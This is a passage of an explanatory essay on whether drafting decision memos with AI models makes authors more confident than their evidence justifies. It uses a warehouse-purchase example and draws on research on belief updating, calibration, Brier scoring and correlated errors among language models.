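Of the director's 0.25 rise, 0.05 matches the checked content. Presentation adds another 0.03, measured as the difference between the two groups of readers. Only the director showed the remaining 0.17.

"Presentation" is a loose label for the 0.03 because the full memo has both better prose than the list and unchecked claims, such as the one about rising local rents. If someone confirms that rents are rising, that claim can go on the checked list, which may then account for some of the 0.03. The memo's prose may also help readers see why a fact matters, which is a legitimate reason to be more confident. With enough people, the colleague could give another group every claim in the memo, checked or not, as a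 list. Any remaining difference from the full memo would then come from the writing.

The director's share is slightly larger when measured in odds. The odds start at 1.5 and rise to 1.86 for readers of the checked claims, 2.13 for readers of the memo and 5.67 for the director. The checked claims therefore multiplied the odds by 1.24, the rest of the memo by a further 1.14, and whatever affected only the director by 2.67. To justify 0.85, the director would need evidence the readers didn't see that is nearly three times as likely if the warehouse will pay back as if it won't.

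The test measures how much of the director's rise in credence other people share after reading the same material. Their agreement doesn't establish the truth, because the readers could all be wrong. They could be too impressed by a total from an invoice, for example, or too cautious about a business they don't know well.

### What else could explain the other 0.17

Commitment may not explain all of the 0.17. The director spent an afternoon on the question and the readers spent perhaps ten minutes, so several innocent explanations need to be ruled out first.

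The director may know something that isn't in the memo, so before showing the director any results, the colleague should ask what else makes the purchase look good. Perhaps the landlord mentioned on the phone that they plan to redevelop the rented site. If the landlord confirms this by email, the colleague adds it to both the list and the memo and tests them again with new readers, since the original readers may be attached to their earlier answers. If the new memo readers reach 0.80 instead of 0.68, the missing reason accounts for 0.12 of the 0.17 gap, leaving 0.05 to explain.

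The date of the phone call matters because if the director already knew about the landlord's plans when they wrote down 0.60, the plans can't explain a later rise, and they should have been in the brief. People can also come up with reasons to defend a number they already hold. The saved chat and the dated record help show when a reason first appeared.

Research can also improve someone's understanding in ways that are hard to list. After working through the payback calculation several times, the director may see that even a bad year for rents would leave enough to cover the running costs. The colleague can ask the director what happens to the payback if running costs double or the rent falls by a fifth. If the director can't answer, their confidence probably didn't come from understanding the calculation better. If the answers are good, a new reader could spend an hour with the same invoices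 and spreadsheets, without the director or the model present. If that reader also ends up near 0.85, the research probably justified the director's confidence.

A few factual questions at the end, such as what the company paid in rent last year, will identify any readers who skimmed. But removing everyone who fails can distort the comparison, because a six-page memo is easier to skim than a short list, so the people left in the two groups may no longer be alike. It is better to test attention before dividing the readers and to report the results with and without those who fail later. Costello and colleagues had a related problem in their second experiment, where 5.1 per cent of people dropped out of the conversations about conspiracy theories, compared with 0.8 per cent of those who received a single message. They repeated the analysis assuming that no dropout's belief had changed, and the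 effects remained large.

The model may have persuaded the director during the chat with material that the final memo leaves out. To find out, the colleague can give the saved chat to a few new readers. If they reach 0.80, the chat can persuade people who had no hand in the work, so there is less reason to think the director became attached to the conclusion. The director should then check the claims in the chat, because the new readers could also be wrong to believe them.

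A memo can also persuade its author by addressing the author's particular worries. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, lists this as one possible reason why arguing for a position persuades people more than hearing someone else argue for it. If the director mainly worried about sending staff to a distant site, a page on how close the building is would reassure the director but might mean little to a reader worried about insurance. The colleague can ask each reader for their biggest remaining doubt and check whether the memo addresses it.

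Greenwald's own experiments suggest that some of the change may happen before any writing. In the main one, 50 students said whether they preferred a general or a career-focused college education, and Greenwald assigned each a side to defend in an essay. Before writing, they judged ten arguments on their merits. Students who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the arguments for it and rejected those against it. Those who expected to defend the opposite view accepted about equal numbers from each side. The assignment also moved students' final opinions by roughly one to three points on a 20-point scale, although nobody wrote an essay.

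The director was preparing to defend a view they already leaned towards, and Greenwald's students were most one-sided in that situation. A company could test whether this preparation raises confidence by telling some new readers, before they open the memo, that they will have to present its recommendation to the committee. If they become surer than other readers of the same memo, expecting to defend the purchase is enough to raise confidence, and commitment would be a more plausible explanation for the director's confidence too.

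If the gap remains after all these checks, commitment is the most likely explanation left. But the test doesn't measure commitment directly, so the company should not treat 0.17 as a precise estimate of the director's bias.

### Why a few readers are not enough

The numbers in the warehouse example look exact, but with a small group of readers they would be mostly noise. How noisy depends on how differently people respond to the same text. The results that Costello and colleagues published imply a standard deviation of about 20 points out of 100 for changes in belief. If memo readers vary as much, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of n readers is roughly:

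1.96 × 0.20 × √(2 ÷ n)

If a company repeated the test many times, about 95 per cent of the results would fall within this margin of the true difference. The margin for the average rise in one group has a 1 in place of the 2.

| Readers in each group | Margin on the memo readers' average rise | Margin on the difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±0.18 | ±0.25 |
| 10 | ±0.12 | ±0.18 |
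| 50 | ±0.06 | ±0.08 |
| 340 | ±0.02 | ±0.03 |

With ten readers in each group, the estimated effect of presentation would be 0.03, give or take 0.18, so the memo's prose might have made readers much more or much less confident. Even with 340 readers in each group, the margin of error would be as large as the effect. Costello and colleagues compared groups of about 130 people with a standard group of 333, and could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more.

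The gap between the director and the memo readers is easier to see. With ten memo readers, it would be 0.17, give or take 0.12. The margin should be slightly wider because the formula understates it for very small groups. The director has probably moved further than the average reader would.

However, the director is one person, and individuals vary much more than averages do. If readers' changes average 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.20, about one reader in five would rise by 0.25 or more without having written anything. The director might just respond strongly to this kind of evidence. The colleague should count how many memo readers moved as far as the director did. If two out of ten did, the director's rise is not unusual.

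Colleagues who start from the same brief may vary less than Americans discussing conspiracy theories. If their standard deviation were 0.10, every margin in the table would halve, and only about one reader in twenty would move as far as the director. A company can work out this standard deviation for its own readers after running the test a few times.

A company that can find only ten readers should give all of them the checked claims and not try to measure the effect of presentation. Their average rise would be 0.05, give or take 0.12, and even the top of that range is well short of the director's 0.25. The colleague should also ask each reader to say in a sentence or two what did or didn't persuade them. If four of the ten say they can't judge the payback without knowing the running costs, the director will learn more from those answers than from the average.

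### A trial that could answer the general question

Testing one memo can't show whether drafting with a model usually makes authors more confident than their arguments justify. That would take a randomised trial, and no published trial seems to have measured everything needed to answer the question.

Such a trial could give several hundred managers files on real business decisions, with the names changed. Only the researchers would know how each decision turned out. The cases should be unpublished, in case the model saw the outcomes in training. Each manager would read a file, record a credence in the claim the decision depends on, and then write a recommendation either alone or with a current model. Those who write would record a new credence after each round of drafting. Another group would study the file for just as long without writing, to separate the effect of drafting from that of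 learning more about the case.

The closest study is the experiment in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which randomly assigned consultants to write with or without AI. The problem had a known answer, which the graders weren't told. The main results cover correctness, time and grades, but not how sure the consultants or graders were. The experiment also used a single case, on which consultants without AI spent 38 minutes on average, those with GPT-4 spent 31, and those with GPT-4 and training spent 26. A new trial should give every group the same amount of time, or at least adjust for time in the analysis.

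The researchers would also have to decide whether managers choose which recommendation to argue for. Assigning sides at random, as in the debates that Schwardmann and colleagues studied, makes self-persuasion easy to measure. But Greenwald's students were fairly even-handed when they expected to argue against their own view, so random assignment could hide the bias of an author like the director, who argues for a preferred option. The best solution is to let most managers choose their side and to assign the rest at random.

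Readers would then judge the memos without knowing how a case turned out or whether a model had helped. Some would score argument quality, and others would give credences before and after reading either a full memo or its checked claims. Using separate groups prevents the scoring from influencing the credences. The researchers could also ask readers how sure the author seems. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with what the writers reported about themselves, and found that help from a model made the impressions less accurate.

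Scoring the quality of a memo's reasoning separately from its accuracy would show whether better-reasoned memos are more often right. Forecasting tournaments offer a method. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares forecasters' written reasons with the accuracy of their forecasts, and one part of the analysis covers 1,770 forecasters. In nearly all the explanations, the reasons agreed with the forecast, so a memo whose reasons all support its recommendation is not unusual.

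The trial could have several outcomes:

| What rises when authors use a model instead of drafting alone | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Argument quality, accuracy, and the credences of authors and claim-list readers | Better arguments |
| Memo readers' credences, but not accuracy or claim-list readers' credences | More persuasive writing |
| Only the authors' credences | Commitment, or persuasion during the chat |

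A mixture of these is more likely than any one alone. Accuracy matters most, because authors may be right to become more confident. If their average credence rises from 0.60 to 0.85 and about 85 per cent of their claims come true, the model has helped them.

Trials that measured accuracy without memo-writing have produced conflicting results. In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price, then either consult ChatGPT or talk to their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse. Talking to peers made forecasts more cautious and more accurate. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), by contrast, 991 people answered six forecasting questions, and those with an advanced model were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than those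 with a weaker one that gave no forecasts. This was true even when the researchers had designed the advanced model to be overconfident.

Groups may benefit too, at least on some questions. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) describes teams that made forecasts with or without AI agents in their meetings. On one type of question, teams with agents did better than the betting odds implied, and their advantage over teams without agents was borderline statistically significant. On the other type, both kinds of team did worse than the odds implied. Participants still said the agents had led to smarter forecasts, so a trial should not rely on memo authors' own estimates of how much a model helped.

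The choice of questions could explain much of the disagreement. With only one share price to forecast, whether optimism looks like good judgement or a mistake depends on which way that price moves. Even six questions may be too few. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, leaving out one unusual question raised the better-designed assistant's advantage to 41 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the overconfident one. A trial of decision memos would therefore need dozens of cases, with the tempting recommendation right in some and wrong in others.

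## Checking one's own confidence across many memos

Testing a memo on fresh readers takes at least ten colleagues. An author who writes memos regularly can also run a check alone by logging their credences before and after drafting each one. A single rise from 0.60 to 0.85 could come from good research. If forty memos in a row show a similar rise, the author should ask why the research never lowers their credence.

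### Why a rational person can't predict the change

Suppose the director is 0.60 confident that the warehouse will pay back, and is about to call the haulage firm that might rent the spare floor space. The firm will agree with probability 0.8 if the warehouse is going to pay back and 0.2 if it isn't, so the director should expect a yes with probability 0.56 (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). A yes would raise the director's confidence to about 0.86, and a no would lower it to about 0.27. The average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each answer, is exactly the director's current 0.60.

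The same holds for any claim h and any possible finding e:

p(h) = p(e) × p(h | e) + p(not e) × p(h | not e)

The left side is the person's present credence, and the right side is the average of the two credences they might have later. The equation must hold because if h is true, then e is either true as well or false. A rational person's expected future credence therefore equals their present one, which mathematicians call the martingale property.

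The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives an example of treating opposite outcomes as evidence for the same conclusion. It cites Spee, a confessor to accused witches, whose accusers took it as proof of guilt if a woman fled and said the devil had detained her if she stayed. A director may be making the same mistake if their confidence in buying rises both when the model finds no objection and when it finds one and answers it.

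Now suppose the log shows that the director's credence rises by about 0.20 during the drafting of nearly every memo. The director can then predict the rise before starting the next one. If drafting is certain to turn up reasons as good as the usual ones, the director should already be more confident. But the director should distrust the drafting if it would raise credence whether or not the reasons were good.

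Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, worked out how much to distrust your own future opinion. In one example, you are 90 per cent sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. He is so eloquent that you will be certain of whatever he announces, even if he is guessing. Today, though, you should put the chance of heads, if he announces heads, at only 95 per cent, because there is a 10 per cent chance that he is guessing and half of his guesses are wrong.

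Briggs's general rule is to take the future credence and subtract the amount by which you expect it to exceed what the evidence will support. For Persi the excess is 0.05. In an earlier calculation, a convincing draft justified raising the director's credence from 0.60 to only about 0.63. If such a draft always leaves the director at 0.85, the excess is about 0.22, and the director should treat that 0.85 as about 0.63.

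Drafting may also do both good and harm. Briggs considers a university that teaches its students to notice a new kind of evidence but also leads them to overvalue it. The students should take their future opinions seriously but discount them. A director is in much the same position when drafting turns up real invoices along with weak arguments.

### Steady rises and ambiguous evidence

Only the average change has to be zero. A director at 0.60 might have an 80 per cent chance of rising to 0.65 and a 20 per cent chance of falling to 0.40. The director's confidence would then rise slightly after most such memos, and this would be rational. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) makes this point about forecasts that creep upwards, say from 0.60 to 0.63, 0.69 and 0.72, before the event happens. Good forecasting can produce such a path when bad news is rare and serious, though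 many people take it as a sign of sluggish thinking.

But large falls do have to appear occasionally. With the chances above, an author would write twenty memos without one only about 1 per cent of the time.

A deeper objection is that even the average change may be predictable for a rational person. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, argues that this can happen when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it isn't obvious how one should respond to it. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* disputes the argument. Evidence about a warehouse is often ambiguous, so a drift in the director's log doesn't prove that the drafting is at fault, though it is a reason to check. Dorst's proof assumes that rational people expect new evidence to improve their decisions, or at least not to worsen them. If the drift is of this harmless kind, it shouldn't make the director's credences less accurate,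 and the log can eventually test that.

### Does the change depend on where the author started?

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used the martingale property to measure belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency for credences to move further in the direction they already leaned. They fitted a straight line to many pairs of credences:

change in credence = a + M × starting credence + error

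Their score is the slope, M. If credences don't change on average, whatever their starting level, M is zero apart from chance. A positive M means high credences tend to rise more than low ones, or low ones tend to fall.

Here are four invented memos from the director's log. In the first two, the director doubted the claim from the start and recommended against the proposal.

| Claim | Before drafting | After drafting | Change |
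|---|---|---|---|
| New software will halve ordering errors | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| A second supplier will prevent shortages | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| A night shift will clear the backlog by June | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Electric vans will cut fuel costs by a third | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.15 |

The starting credences average 0.50 and the changes average 0.025. To get the slope, the director multiplies each memo's distance from the average start by its distance from the average change. These products add up to 0.065. Dividing that by the sum of the squared distances from the average start, 0.10, gives a slope of 0.65. A memo that started 0.10 higher than another tended to change by 0.065 more. All four times, the director moved further in the direction of the original leaning.

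The slope can miss a drift that is the same in every memo. If four memos start at 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 and each rises by 0.20, the slope is zero, although the director could have predicted every change. So the director should also calculate the average move towards the initial leaning, counting a fall as positive when the credence started below 0.50. That average is 0.10 for the four memos in the table and 0.20 for these four. For a rational author, it should be close to zero over many memos.

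He and his colleagues studied language models, not people. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, questions from forecasting sites, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. A separate model read each chain of reasoning and estimated the credence expressed at each step. When the models reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions.

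These slopes are much smaller than the director's 0.65, but each covers one step of reasoning, while the director's covers an entire drafting session. They may add up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong made little difference. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, no slope was clearly different from zero, though every slope was positive in debates about papers.

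Applying the score to a person's log extends this work, which studied models reasoning without looking anything up. The mathematics is the same, but the director reports their own credences, chooses the topics and might write only ten memos a year. The director also collects invoices and makes phone calls between the two entries.

### Movement and uncertainty

A second test uses the credences recorded during drafting as well as the first and last. People who become much surer have usually had some surprises on the way. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) expresses this idea as an equation. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in credence, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the credence. Uncertainty is 0.25 at a credence of 0.50 and falls to zero at 0 or 1. For a rational person, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on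 average.

An earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin (2019), gives the example of someone watching two tosses of a fair coin and hoping for two heads. Their credence starts at 0.25, so their uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the credence drops to 0 and the movement is 0.0625. If it is heads, the credence rises to 0.50 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 0.3125. Each happens half the time, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty.

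The equation follows from the martingale property. For one step from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty works out as:

(2p − 1) × (p − q)

For a rational person, q equals p on average, so the result averages zero. If credences above 0.50 tend to rise, or those below it tend to fall, the result is negative and there is too little movement. At exactly 0.50 the first bracket is zero, so the test can't detect any error in a step that starts there.

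Suppose the director recorded credences of 0.60, 0.68, 0.75, 0.81 and 0.85 for the warehouse, one before drafting and one after each of four rounds. The squared changes add up to a total movement of 0.0165. Uncertainty fell from 0.24 to 0.1275, a drop of 0.1125. The movement was only about 15 per cent of that drop, because the director became much surer in four small steps, all upward.

That one path doesn't prove anything. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless they make a gaffe. Suppose a hundred days remain and the politician has an even chance of getting through them all. Each quiet day slightly raises an observer's credence in a win, and if no gaffe comes, the credence climbs from 0.50 to 1 with a total movement of only about 0.003. That is far less than the 0.25 fall in uncertainty, but in the other half of cases a gaffe sends the credence to 0, and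 the large drop brings the average movement up to 0.25. The director's four rounds could be like four quiet days, in which a surveyor might have reported a leaking roof but didn't.

If the gap persists over many memos, luck becomes a poor explanation. Augenblick and Rabin show that, in simple settings, too little movement can come from giving too much weight to one's existing view or too little weight to new evidence. The first leaves an author too sure and the second usually leaves them not sure enough, so they call for opposite corrections. The second is common too. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people learning about an AI system's accuracy revised their views in the right direction, but only half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes.

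Credences can also move too much, and this may be more common among forecasters. Augenblick and Rabin analysed 593,218 probability estimates from 3,408 volunteers who forecast world events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' credences moved 20 per cent more than their uncertainty fell, with the actual outcome added to the end of each series of estimates. Volunteers whose credences moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half, so a log may show a lasting habit.

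An author can make both mistakes in the same memo. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people evidence of 16 different strengths. Participants treated very weak evidence as if it were about twice as strong as it was, and underreacted to strong evidence. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.8. A convincing draft has a ratio of about 1.12, which is in the range where people overreact, while the haulage firm's written commitment has a ratio of 4, which is in the range where they underreact. The two errors could partly cancel out in a movement test.

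### Scoring the log against what happened

Both tests look only at how credences change. An author could pass them while being consistently wrong, so the log also needs a column for outcomes. The most common way to score a probability comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, addressed a dispute, already more than half a century old, about how to tell good forecasts from bad ones. For a claim that turns out either true or false, the usual form of the Brier score is:

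(credence − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the credence and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the warehouse fails to pay back within three years, the director's final credence of 0.85 scores 0.7225, and the original 0.60 would have scored 0.36. If it does pay back, the scores are 0.0225 and 0.16. Someone who always answers 0.50 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

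A single outcome says little about whether drafting helped, since a well-supported 0.85 will still be wrong 15 per cent of the time. The author should average the scores before and after drafting over the whole log. Suppose ten memos each went from 0.60 to 0.85:

| Claims that came true | Average score before drafting | Average score after drafting |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
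| 8 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Raising confidence from 0.60 to 0.85 improves accuracy only if more than 72.5 per cent of such claims come true, which is the midpoint between the two. If eight in ten come true, the director was right to become surer, even though the rise in the log was completely predictable, and the mistake was to start too low. If only six in ten come true, the director would have done better to ignore the effect of drafting and keep the first number.

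The log can also show whether the author is well calibrated, meaning that claims given a credence of 0.85 come true about 85 per cent of the time, and likewise for other credences. An author's Brier score improves with both calibration and the ability to tell good proposals from bad ones. An author who gives every claim 0.60, and sees 60 per cent of them come true, is perfectly calibrated, but gives a warehouse and a fleet of vans the same credence, which doesn't help anyone choose between them.

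He and colleagues used the Brier score to check whether entrenchment goes with worse forecasts. On the forecasting questions, combinations of model and instructions whose slopes were further from zero had worse scores. When models reasoned alone, scores were slightly better than 0.25 at a slope of zero and worse than 0.25 at a slope of 0.04. The researchers found no such link for decisions about scientific papers, and suspected that the real decisions were too noisy to serve as right answers. These are correlations between groups of forecasts, so a weaker model might be both more entrenched and less accurate. The link also may not exist for people writing memos.

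A short run of successes can hide overconfidence. *Rational predictions often update predictably* gives an example in which ten events each have a 90 per cent chance of happening and a forecaster says 99 per cent for all of them. If nine happen, the forecaster scores better on those nine than someone who said 90 per cent, but has a worse average over all ten (0.098 against 0.090) because of the one miss. An author who becomes surer with every memo could likewise do well for several years before a serious failure.

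### How many memos it takes

Few managers will write enough memos for a firm answer. If the changes in credence scatter around the fitted line about as widely as the starting credences scatter around their average, the margin of error on the slope is roughly 1.96 ÷ √n, or ±0.44 with 20 memos and ±0.20 with 100. The four memos in the earlier table give a much neater result only because their invented numbers lie almost exactly on a line.

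For the movement test, Augenblick and Rabin suggest as a rule of thumb that the squared changes across the whole data set should add up to at least 3. At 0.0165 per memo, the director would need about 180 memos. The director could also legitimately use only the first and last credence for each memo, which raises the movement to 0.0625 per memo, but would still need 48 memos.

Checking claims against outcomes isn't much quicker. If only 60 per cent of the director's claims come true, drafting makes the average Brier score worse by 0.0625, and it would take about 60 memos for the margin of error to shrink to that size. Calibration is just as slow to measure. An author who is right to say 0.85 should expect 17 of 20 claims to come true, but 14 wouldn't be surprising.

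Adding more claims from each memo helps a little. The director could record credences for claims about the running costs, the number of new orders and the date when the building will be ready, all of which the company can check long before three years are up. But claims about one building tend to come true or fail together, so five of them are weaker evidence of how well calibrated the director is than one claim from each of five memos.

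A small log can still prompt questions. If the last eight memos all moved towards the director's leaning, the director can reread them and ask what evidence moved each one.

### Careless starting credences

If the director's real credence is 0.60 but they write 0.65 in a hurry, the recorded starting credence is 0.05 too high and the recorded change is 0.05 too low. Over many memos, slips like this pull the slope downwards. Suppose the director's real starting credences have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the typical slip is 0.05. A perfectly rational author would then get a slope of about −0.10, and an author with a true slope of 0.11 would get zero and wrongly conclude that there was no problem.

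Random slips also add movement. In simulations by Augenblick and Rabin, the effect was 2 per cent when nearly all reports of a true credence of 0.50 fell between 0.45 and 0.55, and 8 per cent when the range was twice as wide. In both tests, such slips make an entrenched author look more rational than they are, so a clearly positive slope understates the entrenchment and a slope of zero does not rule it out.

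The author can reduce the problem by recording the starting credence twice, on different days, without rereading the first entry. They use the first entry as the starting credence and subtract the second from the final credence to get the change. An error in either entry then affects only one of the two numbers. The slope will still be somewhat too close to zero.

### Missing memos and missing outcomes

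Suppose the director looks into ten purchases, each with a starting credence of 0.60. Six investigations go well, and the credence rises to 0.80. The other four go badly, so the credence falls to 0.30 and the director drops the idea without writing a memo. The average final credence is still 0.60, as it should be. But a log of finished memos contains six rises of 0.20 and no falls, which makes a rational director look entrenched. To avoid this, the director has to open a log entry when the question first comes up and record a final credence even if they drop the idea.

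Authors also mostly write memos for options they already like. If every starting credence lies between 0.55 and 0.75, the slope depends on small differences and its margin of error grows, so the average move towards the initial leaning is more useful. Logging some memos on questions where the author has no preference, such as a choice between two insurers, would help show whether confidence rises as much there.

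Outcomes are also missing for the proposals that the committee rejected, so the director can score only the approved ones, which aren't a fair sample. A committee that knows the business well may reject the director's worst ideas, which makes the director's record look better than their judgement. If the committee instead approves whatever sounds most confident, it will select the memos in which the director was most overconfident, and these will look worse than the rest.

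The best partial remedy is to include claims that somebody can check whichever way the vote goes, such as "Average warehouse rents in the area will rise by at least 5 per cent next year." The director's accuracy on these claims is some guide to their accuracy on the payback, though rents may be easier to predict.

### Entries written to look rational

An author who knows the tests can easily pass the first two. Writing the same credence before and after every memo gives a slope of zero, no movement and no fall in uncertainty. Inventing a few drops in credence would hide a drift almost as well. An honest author may do something similar without meaning to, by remembering that their credence rose in the last three memos and lowering the next number slightly.

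The Brier score is harder to cheat, because authors get the best expected score by entering the probability they actually believe. But this encourages honest credences only when the author wants each score to be good. Someone who wants to show that drafting with a model improves their judgement can enter a careless 0.50 at the start, so that almost any later number looks like progress.

Sealing the first entry with a colleague stops the author from changing it later, but the author can still enter a dishonest number. The log is most reliable when authors keep it for their own use, because if a manager judges them by their slopes, they have a reason to report whatever numbers produce a good slope.

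## How an organisation should handle memos drafted with AI

A log of past memos helps an author over several years, but the executive committee has to decide about the warehouse at its next meeting. Its members have a well-written memo, a director who is 85 per cent sure, and perhaps an hour. Some of their habits for judging memos date from a time when every page took real work to write.

### What good writing used to show

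Readers used to be able to learn something about a memo's author from how carefully it was written. Writing clearly about a building, for example, takes time and some grasp of the figures, so careless authors tended to produce careless memos. Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal, meaning one that capable or diligent people can send more easily than others.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured such a signal on Freelancer.com, where freelancers apply for small coding jobs with a short proposal and a price. Before language models became common, employers favoured proposals tailored to their job. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. This preference made sense because tailored proposals took more effort, and freelancers who made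 that effort were more likely to complete the job. After models spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether a freelancer would complete the job, and employers were willing to pay much less for it. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals revealed nothing about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. The committee's decisions should suffer less, since it has known the director for years. But it doesn't know how carefully the director worked on this particular purchase, and it can no longer learn much about that from the prose.

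Polished prose may even be a sign of weaker work when a memo is drafted with AI. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million papers that scientists had posted online up to June 2024. Among recent papers, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a journal or at a conference if they showed no sign of AI help, but less likely if they did. Referees' scores at a 2024 machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The study identified AI help from abstracts alone, and scientists with weaker results may rely on models more, so we can't conclude that the models made the papers worse. Complex prose also isn't what makes a memo good. Still, a committee looking for signs of care would do better to look for evidence that someone had to make a phone call to get, such as a written offer from the landlord.

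### Several memos with the same mistake

Suppose the finance department and the sales manager also write memos about the warehouse, and all three recommend buying. Members may count this as three opinions. How much it is really worth depends on how far the authors' errors go together:

effective number of judgements = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judgements and r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Three memos are worth about 2.1 independent ones when r is 0.2, and about 1.2 when r is 0.77.

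The 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), in which Spiro asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. All three models also put the chance of "yes" too high, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Models that share this bias could all overestimate the chance that a purchase will pay for itself.

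Several copies of one model provide little more independent judgment than a single copy. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and their joint market was no more accurate than one agent.

Giving each department a different company's model is only a partial safeguard against errors, because different models often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

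These correlations partly reflect the questions. As *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out, models that all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will look alike even if nothing else connects them. Spiro's measure has a similar weakness. It subtracts the outcome, 1 or 0, from each forecast, so two people who answered 0.50 to everything would have perfectly correlated errors even if neither had influenced the other. Spiro also checked whether a crowd of experienced human forecasters had moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT appeared. Spiro found no sign of a shift beyond what the facts explained, but the study could easily have missed a small one.

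Memo authors also add their own facts, which should make their errors less alike than the models' errors. The committee can check this by asking each author where the main figures came from. If all three memos rely on the same unsourced forecast of rising rents, their agreement about rents adds no evidence beyond that forecast.

### What two experiments with managers measured

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025) describes an experiment by Parra-Moyano and colleagues in which nearly 300 managers and executives saw recent Nvidia share prices and predicted the price a month ahead. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more confident and made worse forecasts, while those who talked to peers made better ones.

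Parra-Moyano et al. suggest that ChatGPT relied on past trends and sounded authoritative, while colleagues supplied some scepticism. That is plausible, but comparing two groups can't show which of these mattered.

The result for accuracy depends on a single share price. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ChatGPT users predicted $110 on average and the others $102. The ChatGPT users' average would be closer only if the price ended above $106. The rise in confidence doesn't depend on what the share did next, so the committee can take that finding more seriously. A director who has consulted a model may arrive more confident than one who has consulted colleagues, and the committee will have to check separately whether the extra confidence is justified.

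The best evidence that models improve work inside a company comes from an experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods manufacturer. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), 776 employees developed ideas for real products in a one-day online workshop in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Experts who didn't know who had written each proposal, or how, then rated it from 1 to 10.

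| | Gain in rated quality over working alone without AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 |

People working alone with AI also took 16 per cent less time. Without AI, engineers and scientists tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used it. A second person still seemed to matter for the very best work. About 15 per cent of proposals from pairs with AI reached the top tenth, compared with 6 per cent from people working alone without AI, and AI gave people working alone no clear advantage on this measure.

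These results are ratings of proposals, and nobody measured whether the products sold. The AI-assisted proposals were also much longer, which may have impressed some raters. In the consulting experiment with the brand case, graders gave high marks to well-written wrong answers. The task at Procter & Gamble was to come up with new ideas, which is only part of a memo author's job and very little of a committee's. The later journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* concludes that AI mainly improved the ideas people generated, while human judgement remained valuable for choosing between them. A model might usefully suggest a third option for the director's memo, such as buying the building jointly with the haulage firm, but the experiment gives weaker support for letting it choose among the three.

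The employees who used AI were also 9 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to reach the top tenth. That question asked them to rank their work against their colleagues', whereas the Nvidia experiment concerned a claim about the world, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A director could be modest about the memo and still be too sure about the payback.

### Committee members who use a model

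Busy members may paste the memo into a model and ask for an assessment. Scientists have already done much the same with peer review. Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews of about 9,000 papers for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Each paper had one review by a person and one by a model, according to detection software. In their abstract, the models' scores are a full point higher, but the averages in the results are 4.43 and 4.13, so the gap to use is 0.3.

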